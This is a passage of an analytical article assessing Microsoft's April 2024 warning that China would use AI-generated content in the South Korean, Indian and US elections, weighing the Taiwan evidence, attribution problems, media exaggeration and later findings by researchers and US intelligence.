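# Microsoft's April 2024 warning about Chinese AI-generated content in elections: the evidence and the outcome

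## What did Microsoft report and predict in April 2024?

On 4 April 2024 Microsoft published *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024), a fifteen-page report by its Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks influence operations by foreign states. The report covers what Chinese and North Korean groups had been doing online since June 2023. Much of it is about hacking, including Chinese espionage against Pacific island governments and American defence contractors, and North Korean theft of cryptocurrency. Six pages deal with Chinese influence operations. In a few sentences on the last page, under the heading "Looking ahead", MTAC forecast that China would use AI-generated content around that year's elections in South Korea, India and the United States, and news coverage focused on this forecast.

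### MTAC, Spamouflage and "AI content"

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape what a target audience thinks. It doesn't require hacking, and usually relies on fake social media accounts, websites that pose as independent, and a steady supply of posts, pictures and videos for them to share. MTAC grew out of Miburo, a company that specialised in spotting such operations, which Microsoft bought (Microsoft, 2022). Miburo's founder, Clint Watts, was running MTAC when the warning came out.

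Researchers commonly call the network at the centre of the report Spamouflage. The security company Mandiant calls it Dragonbridge, and in April 2024 Microsoft called it Storm-1376. Microsoft gives a provisional "Storm" name to a cluster of activity until it has high confidence about the origin or identity of the people behind it. The company later renamed the network Taizi Flood, using "Flood" as its family name for influence operations. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Gingham Typhoon's Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific* (2024), MTAC analyst Nick Monaco explained that the team changed the name because it now had enough attribution evidence. So at the time of the warning, Microsoft described Spamouflage without qualification as linked to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) while still using a temporary name for it. Microsoft could have been sure whom the network served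 without knowing which office ran it.

Microsoft reported that the network operated across more than 175 websites and 58 languages. These figures measure the network's output, but Monaco said its posts often reach only other Spamouflage accounts, and that the big platforms have done fairly well at detecting them or limiting their visibility. He called the network a hydra because new accounts replace the ones that platforms remove.

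Microsoft uses "AI content" to mean media that AI generated or enhanced. The term covers both a wholly synthetic newsreader and genuine footage with an artificial voice laid over it. In Microsoft's 17 April follow-up, *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), MTAC judged the mixed kind more convincing to audiences, as well as cheaper and simpler to make. Because the term is so broad, a single meme retouched with AI would be enough to fulfil a prediction that China will produce AI content.

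### The evidence from outside Taiwan

Microsoft's only election example was Taiwan's January 2024 vote. Microsoft wrote that this was the first time it had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Most of its other examples involved disasters and diplomatic disputes, and the amount of AI content in them varied considerably.

The clearest example followed the wildfires that devastated the Hawaiian island of Maui in August 2023. Spamouflage accounts claimed that the US government had started the fires to test a "weather weapon". Microsoft found the text in at least 31 languages on dozens of websites and platforms, often alongside AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses. Monaco said that the pictures looked real to the naked eye and that MTAC had used in-house tools, among other techniques, to identify them. The Japan Times (2023) reported more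 cautiously that the photographs "appeared" to come from AI programs, and counted the posts among the first known to use such tools to make disinformation more believable.

Outside researchers found the same campaign. The security company Recorded Future found it in more than 25 languages and traced it to a network "likely" run from China by government-aligned actors (*Converging Narratives on Hawaii Wildfires Advance Different Influencers’ Objectives*, 2023). Wang and Xu, investigating for the media-monitoring company NewsGuard, identified 85 accounts on 14 platforms (*Pro-China Disinformation Campaign Claims US Started Maui Fires*, 2023). They could not determine whether the Chinese government was directly involved, though Meta told them that some of the Facebook accounts belonged to a spam operation from China that it had watched since 2019. China's foreign ministry called the accusation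 of spreading disinformation "completely unfounded", VOA reported.

Wang and Xu also counted only 564 likes, comments and reposts across the whole campaign. The posts that displayed a view count had 40 views in total. One Korean-language tweet had no likes but 341 reposts, all from Arabic-language accounts, so bots may well have supplied most of the 564. The video that the accounts shared was an old TikTok clip about an explosion in Chile, and it wasn't AI-generated either.

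The second campaign began when Japan started releasing treated radioactive wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant into the Pacific on 24 August 2023. Spamouflage posted in Japanese, Korean, English and other languages, casting doubt on the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that the release was safe. Some posts accused the United States of poisoning other countries to preserve its "water hegemony". Microsoft was less definite about the use of AI in this campaign. In the main text it wrote only that the material bore "the hallmarks of AI generation", although in a caption it described some of the memes as AI-generated without qualification. It also reported that influencers tied to Chinese state media had uploaded three videos identical to Spamouflage's, which may point to coordination.

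A Korean-language branch of this campaign is the closest the report comes to a precedent for its forecast about South Korea. Its hundreds of posts, some on Korean platforms such as Kakao Story and Tistory, amplified Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the opposition Minjoo party, who had denounced the release and gone on hunger strike for 24 days. The anger over the release was genuine and predated Spamouflage's involvement, which is why Monaco called the issue close to ideal for an influence operation. But Microsoft did not describe the Korean posts in particular as AI-made, and the campaign concerned a Japanese policy, not an election.

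In November 2023, a train carrying molten sulphur derailed in Kentucky. About a week later, Spamouflage began asking whether the US government had caused the accident and was hiding something, and some posts compared it to conspiracy theories about 9/11 and Pearl Harbor. Microsoft does not mention AI in its account of the episode.

Monaco described the persona accounts, fake profiles that pose as American voters, as a separate network from Spamouflage and said their operators work much harder to make each account look genuine. MTAC had caught Chinese accounts posing as US voters before the 2022 midterm elections, according to Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023), and in April 2024 it reported a small, steady increase in their number. The accounts on X dated from as early as 2012 or 2013 but took up their current identities only in early 2023, which suggested to MTAC that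 the operators had recently acquired or repurposed them. They posted about drugs, immigration and race, and often ended by asking whether followers agreed or supported a particular presidential candidate.

AI plays a minor part here too. Microsoft noted in a caption that the accounts' pictures were "sometimes" AI-enhanced. Two posts that Microsoft reproduced on 17 April had drawn about 3,000 views each, a modest number but far more than the Maui posts drew.

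MTAC attributed the persona accounts to the CCP with "moderate confidence", a term the team borrowed from the US intelligence agencies and defined in Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023). Analysts weigh technical evidence (who registered a domain, which IP addresses an account uses), behavioural evidence such as posting patterns, and context, including who stands to gain. "Moderate" means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. MTAC described the persona accounts' histories and habits but published no technical evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution, which one part of the forecast depends on.

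### The forecast

The "Looking ahead" page contains five claims that later events could in principle bear out or contradict.

| Claim | Microsoft's words | What it would take to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese actors will target the three elections | "likely" to "work toward targeting these elections" | Preparation is enough, even if nobody outside sees it |
| China will use AI content | "at a minimum, create and amplify AI-generated content that benefits their positions" | Some attributable AI content in each country |
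| The content has little effect | its impact "in swaying audiences remains low" | A judgement about early 2024, with no promise about November |
| Experiments will go on and could pay off | they "will continue" and "may prove effective down the line" | More AI content; the second half has no deadline |
| Influence actors will sound out Americans | "prepared to see" them "research perspectives on US politics" | Further questions to voters, plus some sign of the motive |

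MTAC gave no probabilities and no test for judging whether its predictions had come true. This is consistent with its attribution model, which tells analysts to use words such as "likely" and "probably" but attaches no percentages to them. The claim about AI content is the most firmly worded of the five, using "will" rather than "may". It is also the easiest to satisfy, since MTAC didn't specify quantity, quality or audience. The claim that matters most to a voter, that such content might one day work, is so vague that almost nothing could refute it.

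MTAC had made a stronger prediction about the United States in September 2023, when Microsoft wrote that it was "nearly certain" that Chinese influence actors would target US elections again. In April 2024 it used the word "likely", in a prediction that covered three countries and both hackers and propagandists.

Of the three elections, only the American one, on 5 November, left time to see whether the prediction came true. The report came out six days before South Korea elected its parliament on 10 April, so most of that campaign was already over by then. India voted in phases from 19 April to 1 June, starting fifteen days after the report. MTAC seems to have been thinking mainly of the American election, and wrote about it again on 17 April. It said foreign influence activity had begun more slowly than in 2016 or 2020, but it expected Russia, Iran and China all to step up their efforts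 before November. It added that state actors' AI content had rarely spread widely on social media, and that crude forgeries, such as fake news stories under a stolen media logo, got several times more views than any fully synthetic video it had assessed.

### From report to headline

Microsoft announced the report the same day in a blog post, Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*, which is worded more strongly in places. Most people who heard of the warning did not get it from the "Looking ahead" page. The clearest difference is in how the two documents describe the questions put to American voters. In the report, MTAC wrote that the tactic "may" be a bid for engagement, "or possibly" a way to learn about Americans' political views. In the blog post, Microsoft wrote that the questions indicate "a deliberate effort" to find out which voters support what and which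 topics divide them most. Its opening sentence says that China is polling voters to sow division, though a bullet point between the two passages uses the more cautious "could". The report's wording is the better guide to what MTAC knew, because when Monaco discussed the accounts six months later, he still offered two hypotheses, engagement and research, and said that both might be true.

Microsoft's blog post also listed the Kentucky derailment among the subjects of Chinese AI-generated content, which its own report does not support. The post reworded the forecast too. It omitted the "likely" targeting of the elections, leaving only the prediction about AI content, and it replaced the low impact "in swaying audiences" with a low chance of affecting election results, although content can change some people's minds without changing the result of an election.

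News outlets then drew on the blog post. An agency story in Hong Kong Free Press quoted the post's comments about the polling but credited them to the report, so readers saw "deliberate effort" without the qualifier "possibly". The story did include Microsoft's view that there was little evidence of swayed opinions.

Indian outlets went further. Firstpost's *China will disrupt elections in India, US & South Korea using AI* (2024) presents disruption as a certainty in its headline and attributes to Microsoft the claim that China had already held a "dry run" in Taiwan. News On AIR's *Microsoft warns of China’s designs to disrupt upcoming elections in India* (2024), from India's public broadcaster, calls it a "trial run". NDTV's headline, *China Plans To Use AI To Disrupt Elections In India, US*, attributes a plan to China, and India TV's, *Hackers from China using AI to disrupt Indian elections*,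 describes the effort as already under way. The trade site AI News (2024) describes the Chinese groups as working "with assistance from North Korean actors", whereas Microsoft had predicted only that North Korean hackers would, to some extent, target the same elections.

Neither "disrupt" nor "dry run" appears in Microsoft's forecast or in its blog post. The forecast was that China would create content that suits its interests, which is an activity researchers can look for. "Disrupt" describes an effect on an election, and Microsoft had said that the effect so far was low. "Dry run" implies that somebody in Beijing treated Taiwan's election as a rehearsal for the other three votes, and MTAC offered no evidence of that.

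China's official response addressed the headline version of Microsoft's report. The state-run Global Times article *Microsoft's accusation of China using AI to interfere in foreign elections 'baseless'* (2024) summarized the report as a claim that China would try to disrupt elections, and quoted Chinese analysts who called it politically motivated. Much of the article is about American companies using politics to hold back their competitors. One of its complaints is valid, at least for the persona accounts, because Microsoft had not published proof of who controlled them.

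## How strong was the evidence from Taiwan?

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) regards Taiwan as already sovereign. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and wanted the party to lose. The DPP's candidate to succeed President Tsai Ing-wen was Lai Ching-te, also called William Lai. He ran against Hou Yu-ih of the Kuomintang (KMT) and Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party (TPP). Microsoft presented three main pieces of evidence from the campaign: an audio recording, a set of memes and a group of AI-generated newsreaders.

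### Microsoft's exhibits

Taiwanese officials had expected something dramatic just before the vote. MERICS's *In a savvy disinformation offensive, China takes aim at Taiwan election* reports that Liu Wen-Ping, a veteran of Taiwan's justice ministry, worried about a very complex deepfake appearing two days before the election. The closest case in Microsoft's report came on election day, when Spamouflage posted videos in which Terry Gou, the billionaire behind the electronics maker Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the candidates. Gou had left the race in November and formally endorsed nobody.

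Microsoft called the clips "suspected" AI and the voice "likely" AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. That shows the recording was fake, but a human mimic could also have made it, and Microsoft published no analysis of the sound. A picture caption in the report omits the word "likely". Microsoft said YouTube acted before the videos reached "a significant number of users", but gave no view count. Even if YouTube had not acted, the videos would have had only hours to persuade anyone.

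A fake letter from Gou endorsing the same candidate had circulated earlier, and Microsoft cited fact-checks of it dated 1 and 11 January. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* wrongly reports that Microsoft attributed both the audio and the letter to Spamouflage. Microsoft attributed only the audio and did not say who wrote or spread the letter. If the same group had produced both, that would amount to a planned campaign lasting about two weeks, which Microsoft never alleged.

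The memes appeared in December and counted down the days left to remove the DPP from power. Some accused Lai of embezzling money from an infrastructure programme. Microsoft stated without qualification that the memes were AI-generated, but did not explain how it knew. They used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan. This is decent evidence of a mainland author. It is also a reason to doubt that the memes won over many Taiwanese, who would have noticed the foreign script. Microsoft gave no figures for their reach.

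The newsreaders are digital figures that read out a script. Their makers used CapCut, a video editor from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Microsoft wrote that Spamouflage had used such presenters since at least February 2023 and had recently used them more often. For the videos about Taiwanese officials, it cited a newspaper story whose headline credits unnamed "sources". It also noticed the same presenter in a Taiwan campaign and in videos blaming the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar. This connects the two campaigns only loosely, because a commercial tool can supply the same face to many customers. Microsoft again gave no audience figures.

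The most important qualification is that Microsoft credited Spamouflage with making only some of the AI content on its timeline of the campaign, and did not identify who made the rest. In the timeline's caption, Microsoft wrote that the network had "amplified several" of the items and had created content "in at least two campaigns". The caption in the web version omits "at least". Rappler, a Philippine news site, described the timeline and listed the embezzlement memes among the items that Spamouflage amplified, along with a video of an AI actor "revealing" Lai's illegitimate children. If that is right, the Gou audio and the newsreaders are the most likely candidates for the network's own work.

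### The "Secret History" videos

Of the three examples, the newsreaders have the best independent support. In December 2023 an e-book titled "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen" appeared online, accusing Tsai of corruption and promiscuity. The most detailed account of how it was promoted is *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, published five days after the vote. From 2 January, accounts that ASPI linked to Spamouflage flooded X, Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and WeChat with posts about the 318-page document. Between 4 and 10 January, YouTube channels from the same network posted at least 490 videos about it, until YouTube suspended all the channels.

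According to ASPI, at least one video seemed to use a talking portrait from D-ID, an American company that reserves that presenter for paying subscribers. Another seemed to come from Weta365, an app made by the Chinese company Mobvoi. The figure of 490 includes every video that referred to the book, not just distinct AI productions. *From Taipei to Brussels* (Ferenczy and Lau, 2025) puts the number of AI-generated versions on YouTube and TikTok at "over 20", so many of the 490 were probably copies.

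The operators built this campaign in a hurry. Taiwan AI Labs, in its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024), found that most of the YouTube accounts were created between 5 and 8 January and had uploaded only "Secret History" videos. A channel that is a few days old has few subscribers, if any, to watch its videos. The e-book itself had more than 27,000 downloads, according to Ferenczy and Lau, but a download doesn't show that anybody read it or found it through an AI video.

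ASPI rated the connection to Spamouflage as "likely" in one passage and "very likely" in another. Its best evidence is that the accounts had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against Chinese dissidents and had spread disinformation about the Fukushima wastewater. ASPI also found that they tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time, which is weaker evidence than it looks because Taipei is in the same time zone. The document's remaining metadata pointed to a word processor common only in mainland China, and Ferenczy and Lau found errors typical of text converted from simplified to traditional characters. The document's author, who used the pen name Lin Leshu, remains unidentified.

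ASPI also found a second China-based actor, which used less technology but spread its story further. On 7 January an anonymous user of a hacking forum posted a DNA test purporting to show that Lai had an illegitimate child. The columns of figures were misaligned and the usual conclusion was missing. Inauthentic accounts then mentioned the supposed son nearly 20,000 times, more than 13,000 of them on the day before the vote. *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, an academic study by Hung, Fu and colleagues that was led from National Taiwan University, traced the rumour into the mainstream media and the public remarks of a KMT candidate for the legislature. The study classed it as AI-generated content. But ASPI, which discussed the test at length, treated it as a forged document and did not suggest that AI had produced it.

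### What the fact-checkers found

The Taiwan FactCheck Center, an independent organisation, looked at fakes of every kind, whoever made them. In *Seeing is not believing*, Li reported for the centre on 25 December 2023 that most false audio and video about the election still relied on older tricks, such as retouched photographs and old footage with a new caption. One of the few AI cases was a November video in which Lai seemed to praise an alliance between his two opponents. The forger may have used AI on the voice, but reversed Lai's meaning by cutting "not" out of a genuine speech, which any editing program can do.

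AI content became more common in the last weeks before the election. Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, described several videos that appeared after mid-December. In one, a voice like Lai's called him "immoral Lai" and said that the DPP was full of scandals. The centre sent the recording to forensic experts and concluded that the voice was synthetic. In another, the US congressman Rob Wittman appeared to endorse Lai and his running mate. The fact-checkers found that somebody had dubbed an artificial voice onto a 2022 interview about the war in Ukraine with a local television station in Washington. Li thought this fake was harder to spot than the one of Lai, because few Taiwanese know what Wittman sounds like.

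In a third video, an AI-generated host repeated decade-old rumours that Lai had mistresses and children with them. The centre found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had published their first post between September and December 2022, and almost none had posted anything else. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, which handles national security cases, found that Facebook pages had boosted the AI videos and that the videos had reached local groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs. People in Cambodia and Myanmar ran some of the Facebook pages.

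This work confirms that AI fakes of Taiwanese politicians circulated before the election and that someone used batches of fake accounts to spread them. Neither Li nor ASPI mentions the Gou audio, and the public evidence for Microsoft's account of it is essentially Microsoft's own statement.

### Who made the fakes?

Attribution was the hardest part of the case. An analyst can often show that a recording is fake, and sometimes that AI made it, but tying it to a government takes other evidence. Even showing that a recording is fake can be difficult. In August 2023 several news outlets received a 58-second recording in which Ko Wen-je seemed to accuse Lai's team of paying people to attend a welcome party in the United States. Hung and colleagues recount that outside experts struggled to determine whether it was a forgery before the Investigation Bureau judged it very likely a deepfake, a finding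 that did not show who had sent it.

Lacking direct evidence, some commentators reasoned from who would benefit. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, discussed the Ko recording together with deepfakes of Tsai and Lai promoting cryptocurrency. It conceded that no concrete evidence linked them to China, but argued that their fit with Chinese interests "strongly suggests official state involvement". This is a poor inference, because Lai had domestic opponents who also stood to gain, and the cryptocurrency videos came with fraudulent investment links, which suggests ordinary criminals. The Japan Times (2023) reported that police were more careful about one such video of Tsai, considering it almost certainly a deepfake but only "potentially" the work of Chinese agents.

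The same reasoning can mislead in other cases. In one deepfake, Xi Jinping urges the Taiwanese to vote wisely. Li traced one of its earliest appearances to a TikTok account that regularly mocked Xi, though the video looks like Chinese interference. Other users then reposted it with captions presenting it as Xi's support for the KMT or the TPP. The Wittman video praised the DPP, the party that Beijing opposed. Coordination does not prove Chinese involvement either. Of the groups of troll accounts that Taiwan AI Labs tracked on Facebook, the one that shared the most links mainly criticised the CCP.

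There is some evidence that senior Chinese leaders directed the effort. DFRLab's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024) reports that, according to Taiwanese security officials, those leaders met in December 2023 to coordinate their influence on the election, partly to hide Beijing's role. If the officials were right, we would expect proof to be scarce. But the claim comes from one party to the dispute, and it doesn't link any particular video to a specific office. ASPI also complained that researchers have no access to archives of the material that platforms remove. YouTube's quick action against the "Secret History" videos limited their audience, but it also removed much of the evidence that outsiders would need to check who made them.

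### The "first time" claim

Microsoft's "first time" claim about Taiwan covers only what its own threat intelligence staff had "witnessed". AI News reported it as the first "documented" attempt by any state, which would require checking everyone else's records too.

Six weeks after Microsoft's report, CNN (2024) cited current and former US officials who said that Chinese and Iranian operatives had each already prepared AI-generated fakes to influence American voters late in the 2020 campaign, but never released them. The National Security Agency had collected the intelligence, but CNN's sources did not know what the fakes depicted or why the operatives held them back. One former senior official doubted that the technology was good enough and thought that China, unlike Iran, was unwilling to take the risk.

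This doesn't contradict Microsoft's claim, since preparing a fake is not the same as using it on voters. But CNN's report suggests that Chinese interest in AI fakes began before the Taiwan operation, which reflected a greater willingness to publish them. By 2024 the tools were also far cheaper and easier to use. The Taiwan FactCheck Center tried some and found that a user could make a decent AI film in under thirty minutes.

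### What the result can tell us

Lai won the three-way race with about 40 percent of the vote, but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature. ASPI judged that Chinese operations had probably had "minimal impact" on the integrity of the results, and credited Taiwan's fact-checkers and other civic groups. It saw Lai's victory as a sign that China had failed to swing the vote, and attributed the lost majority more to living costs and the DPP's domestic policies. These readings are reasonable, but the result can't confirm them because nobody knows how Taiwan would have voted without the interference. Lai might have won by more, or Beijing's pressure might have helped him. MERICS noted that military threats had helped candidates Beijing disliked in the past.

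AI's role is even harder to isolate. China also applied military, economic and diplomatic pressure, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*. Most online manipulation consisted of ordinary comments and posts, and the amount wasn't overwhelming. In the week to 6 January, Taiwan AI Labs attributed about 42,000 of 2.2 million comments, under 2 percent, to troll accounts. The share was much higher in some places, reaching 21 percent on Tsai's Facebook page.

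None of the studies above compared voters who saw the material with similar voters who did not, or questioned the same people before and after, as measuring an effect would require. Hung and colleagues concluded that false information does not influence political decisions in the short term but does shape debate about national identity in the long term. However, they based this judgement on news reports, government documents and fact-checks, and did not measure either effect. Taiwan News reported that analysts at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence, left the question open because they could not reliably separate manipulation from genuine opinion. Taipei Times (2026) reported that long-running surveys showed no discernible shift in attitudes to independence or unification since 2024. This does not settle the question, because a voter can turn against the DPP without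 changing their mind about either.

### From Taiwan to other countries

Many observers read the Taiwanese election as a preview, as in The Hill's *China’s AI-driven election meddling in Taiwan points to 2024 risks in US*. Doublethink Lab called Taiwan a "laboratory" for Chinese influence. This reading calls for caution, because Chinese propagandists share a language with most Taiwanese and have had years of practice on the island, which the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, identified in 2019 as the country that foreign disinformation targeted most. Even so, they published memes in the wrong script. Their record in English was weaker, and the former official who spoke to CNN said that China, unlike Russia, had trouble understanding which issues divide Americans.

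ASPI drew the opposite lesson, arguing that Taiwan was unusually well defended and that the same tactics might work better in "more divided and less resilient electorates". Both arguments could be true, and the Taiwanese evidence cannot show which matters more, because no one measured the tactics' effect even in Taiwan.

It is easier to generalise from Taiwan about how AI content is produced than about whether it persuades people. A synthetic newsreader can read a script in another language at little extra cost, and Spamouflage was already using one to address English speakers about Myanmar. But the content also has to find viewers, and Lee Foster, a specialist in influence operations, told CNN that distribution was still the main bottleneck and that AI had not solved it. The "Secret History" channels were consistent with his view, but a separate network of YouTube channels, which ASPI had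 found in late 2023, was an exception. It originated in China, used AI voiceovers to promote claims such as China winning the technology war with the United States, and had drawn nearly 120 million views.

Microsoft had good reason, based on the evidence from Taiwan, to expect more Chinese AI content elsewhere, but very little basis for predicting that it would work. The most direct link between Taiwan and another country in Microsoft's warning was small. ASPI found that some of the accounts trying to sway Taiwanese voters were also posting against India's governing party.

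## Did China use AI content in the South Korean, Indian and American elections of 2024?

Researchers publicly identified Chinese AI content about the election only in the American campaign, and none of them measured how much there was. No known public finding ties AI content about the South Korean vote to China. In India, the nearest case was a set of images aimed at Sikhs around the world, and Meta removed the network behind them before it had built a real audience.

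### South Korea

AI fakes circulated before South Korea's parliamentary election of 10 April 2024. The National Election Commission detected 387 deepfake posts between 29 January and 9 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*. *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, a four-country study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, puts the number at 388, about 0.5% of the 74,025 reported breaches of the country's "fake news law". Neither account links any of the deepfakes to China or another foreign state.

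Heavy penalties may have kept the numbers low. Parliament had banned election deepfakes for the 90 days before a vote, with prison terms of up to seven years. Some fakes still reached large audiences. DW's *South Korea battling deepfakes ahead of key election* (2024) describes a YouTube channel that drew hundreds of thousands of hits with a video of President Yoon Suk Yeol giving a toast at a pop singer's wedding that never took place. Nothing in that account points to a foreign author.

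DW reported that Beijing was known to favour the policies of Lee Jae-myung's opposition Democratic Party over those of Yoon's conservatives. It also relayed a Chosun Ilbo report that Chinese media and influencers were systematically producing negative content about Yoon's government during a doctors' strike in the weeks before the election, including a claim that the government had threatened to send strikers to the military. DW did not mention any use of AI in this content.

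In *Implications of Chinese Influence Operations for South Korea and the US-ROK Alliance*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) judges that Chinese activity against South Korea has so far been limited in scale and impact. His examples include 38 fake Korean news websites that Seoul blamed on two Chinese public relations companies in November 2023. He also cites Microsoft's account of the 2023 Korean-language wastewater campaign as a case of China using AI against South Korea, a stronger claim than Microsoft made.

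South Korea's intelligence service was at least as worried about North Korea as about China. According to Asia Business Daily's *Daily Average of 1.62 Million Cyber Threats in Public Sector*, the service warned at a briefing in January 2024 that Pyongyang might hack election systems or spread fake news to divide the public. The election commission later found attempted intrusions by North Korean-sponsored groups. International IDEA says these hackers wanted data about the electoral systems and were not trying to influence opinion. It found "no concrete evidence of major" foreign manipulation of information around the vote, which does not rule out minor cases.

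International IDEA cites a 2024 study in which 37 percent of South Korean voters thought they had encountered foreign interference in the April 2024 election. Yoon later claimed that China had interfered in that election to help justify declaring martial law in December 2024, but both China and the United States rejected his claims. Voters' impressions and Yoon's claims are weak evidence of interference. However, Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that the South Korean government has made only sporadic announcements about Chinese operations and has never published a comprehensive review, so a small campaign could have gone unreported.

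### India

There is better evidence that Chinese operators took an interest in the Indian election. ASPI and Doublethink Lab jointly investigated foreign influence on the vote. *Beijing's online influence operations along the India–China border*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, describes coordinated social media campaigns before and during the election. The accounts criticised the Indian government and the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and tried to inflame social tensions in the north-eastern state of Manipur. ASPI considered the Chinese government "likely" to be responsible.

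The motive is less clear. When The Strategist first reported on anti-BJP accounts in January 2024, it said they were "presumably" meant to affect public sentiment before the election. But India has long suspected Beijing of aiding insurgents in Manipur, and ASPI's later article presents the campaigns as part of a territorial dispute. Beijing would therefore have had reasons to post about Manipur even without an election.

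The finding also does not establish that the operators used AI. Some of the accounts had tried to sway Taiwanese voters in an operation that included AI videos, but that doesn't show how the Manipur posts were made.

In Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report*, Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) describe a network from China that probably used AI, but they do not link it to the election. The network posed as Sikhs and invented an activist movement called Operation K. Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, five Groups and nine Instagram accounts. The operators criticised the Indian government and posted, mainly in English and Hindi, about floods in Punjab, the campaign for an independent Sikh state called Khalistan, and the killing of the Khalistan activist Hardeep Singh Nijjar in Canada.

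Meta calls the movement's posters "likely" AI-generated in its summary, but in its fuller description it says that images were likely either edited with photo software or generated by AI. About 2,700 accounts followed at least one of the Pages and about 1,300 had joined a Group, but most of the engagement came from the network's own fake accounts.

Franklin and colleagues do not mention the Indian election in their account of this network. It targeted the global Sikh community, including people in Canada, Britain, Pakistan and Nigeria, and called for protests in New Zealand and Australia, among other places. Attacks on a government in an election year could reach voters, but Operation K counts as Chinese AI content in the Indian election only under a broad definition of election content.

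One operation clearly did use AI in the Indian election, but an Israeli company ran it. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the company, which OpenAI nicknamed Zero Zeno, used OpenAI's models to generate social media comments about the election. OpenAI disrupted this less than 24 hours after it began.

### Fake Americans

Far more people were looking for Chinese activity in the United States. In April 2024 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online manipulation, described four Spamouflage accounts on X that posed as supporters of Donald Trump. A researcher wrote in Lawfare of having seen a few accounts drop the usual Spamouflage material and start changing their biographies and photographs.

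*The #Americans*, a September 2024 report by the analysis company Graphika, identifies 15 more accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as Americans or as campaigners for causes such as peace, along with a fake news outlet. One account said it would not vote for Joe Biden. Another claimed to live in a state that allowed abortion and to worry about women elsewhere. The operator of a supposed anti-war activist's account explained a three-week silence as a relapse of depression.

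Graphika attributed the accounts to Spamouflage, whereas MTAC had treated the persona accounts it found as a separate network. Unlike MTAC, Graphika published evidence that outsiders could weigh, and taken together it is hard to explain innocently. The accounts reshared one another's posts and known Spamouflage cartoons. One self-described journalism student with "no home in America" posted and then deleted a line of Chinese about a utility bill. The anti-war activist shared an X community under an automatic Chinese caption, and 11 of that community's 25 members were among the same 15 accounts.

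The posts attacked Biden, Trump and later Kamala Harris, questioned the legitimacy of American elections, and dwelt on subjects such as guns and homelessness. Graphika did not say how much of this content was made with AI, but it described some of it as "almost certainly AI-generated", a phrase it defines as a probability of 95 to 99 percent. Its most specific example is a likely AI-generated avatar that appeared both in a Spamouflage-linked video attacking Biden and as the profile picture of one of the fake American accounts.

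That fake American belonged to the Harlan Report, the supposed news outlet, whose X account had earlier posed as a military veteran in New York and then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter. In July 2024 its TikTok account posted a video mocking Biden that drew 1.5 million views (Michigan Public, 2024), the only large audience in Graphika's findings. Graphika mentions AI only in connection with the avatar and does not describe this video as AI-generated. The outlet's videos typically reused footage from real American broadcasters, with a short caption in capital letters across the top, so the video seems to have been made with ordinary editing. The operation's other accounts got little attention from real users discussing the election.

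The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) documented AI images more directly. After a gunman tried to kill Trump in July, a network of fake pro-China accounts on X spread conspiracy theories about the shooting, unflattering clips of Harris and gloomy predictions for American democracy. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) shows AI-generated images that both this network and Spamouflage circulated. The attribution is weaker than Graphika's, since DFRLab said only that the network's behaviour and content resembled Spamouflage's. In November, DFRLab's *Trends in China’s US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024) described Spamouflage-linked accounts that posed as Trump supporters and claimed the election would be "stolen".

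### What the intelligence agencies denied

About three weeks after Graphika's report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published an assessment that seems to contradict it. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) states that China was using AI to shape global views of China and amplify divisive American issues, "but not for any specific operations targeting U.S. election outcomes".

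The findings conflict largely because ODNI was judging whether an operation aimed to change election "outcomes", meaning who won, while Graphika was describing what the accounts posted. A post about a candidate is election content whatever its purpose. For example, Spamouflage accounts shared an image of the radio host Charlamagne tha God thinking of Trump as a "fraud" and Biden as a "coward". The image is about the election, but it seems unlikely to have been meant to help either man. Graphika concluded that the operators did not intend to promote a particular presidential candidate.

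The definitions explain only part of the difference between ODNI and Graphika. ODNI's examples were AI newsreaders and fake accounts with AI profile pictures, which posted about drug use, immigration and abortion. It gave no example of Chinese AI content about the candidates, although Graphika had the avatar video. Posts that question whether an election is legitimate are also hard to classify, because they could discourage voting without favouring anyone. The agencies may have had secret intelligence about Chinese intentions, but they published none of it. Graphika showed its examples but had to infer the intentions from them.

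ODNI did think China was trying to influence some results. Its *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) describes Beijing as focused on down-ballot races, those below the presidency, and still not trying to influence the presidential race. A month before the vote, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) said China was targeting congressional candidates of either party whom it saw as a threat to its core interests, especially over Taiwan. The agencies believed that China was using AI and that it was trying to sway certain races, but they did not connect the two, and in their September statement about AI they denied any connection up to that point.

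### The campaigns against members of Congress

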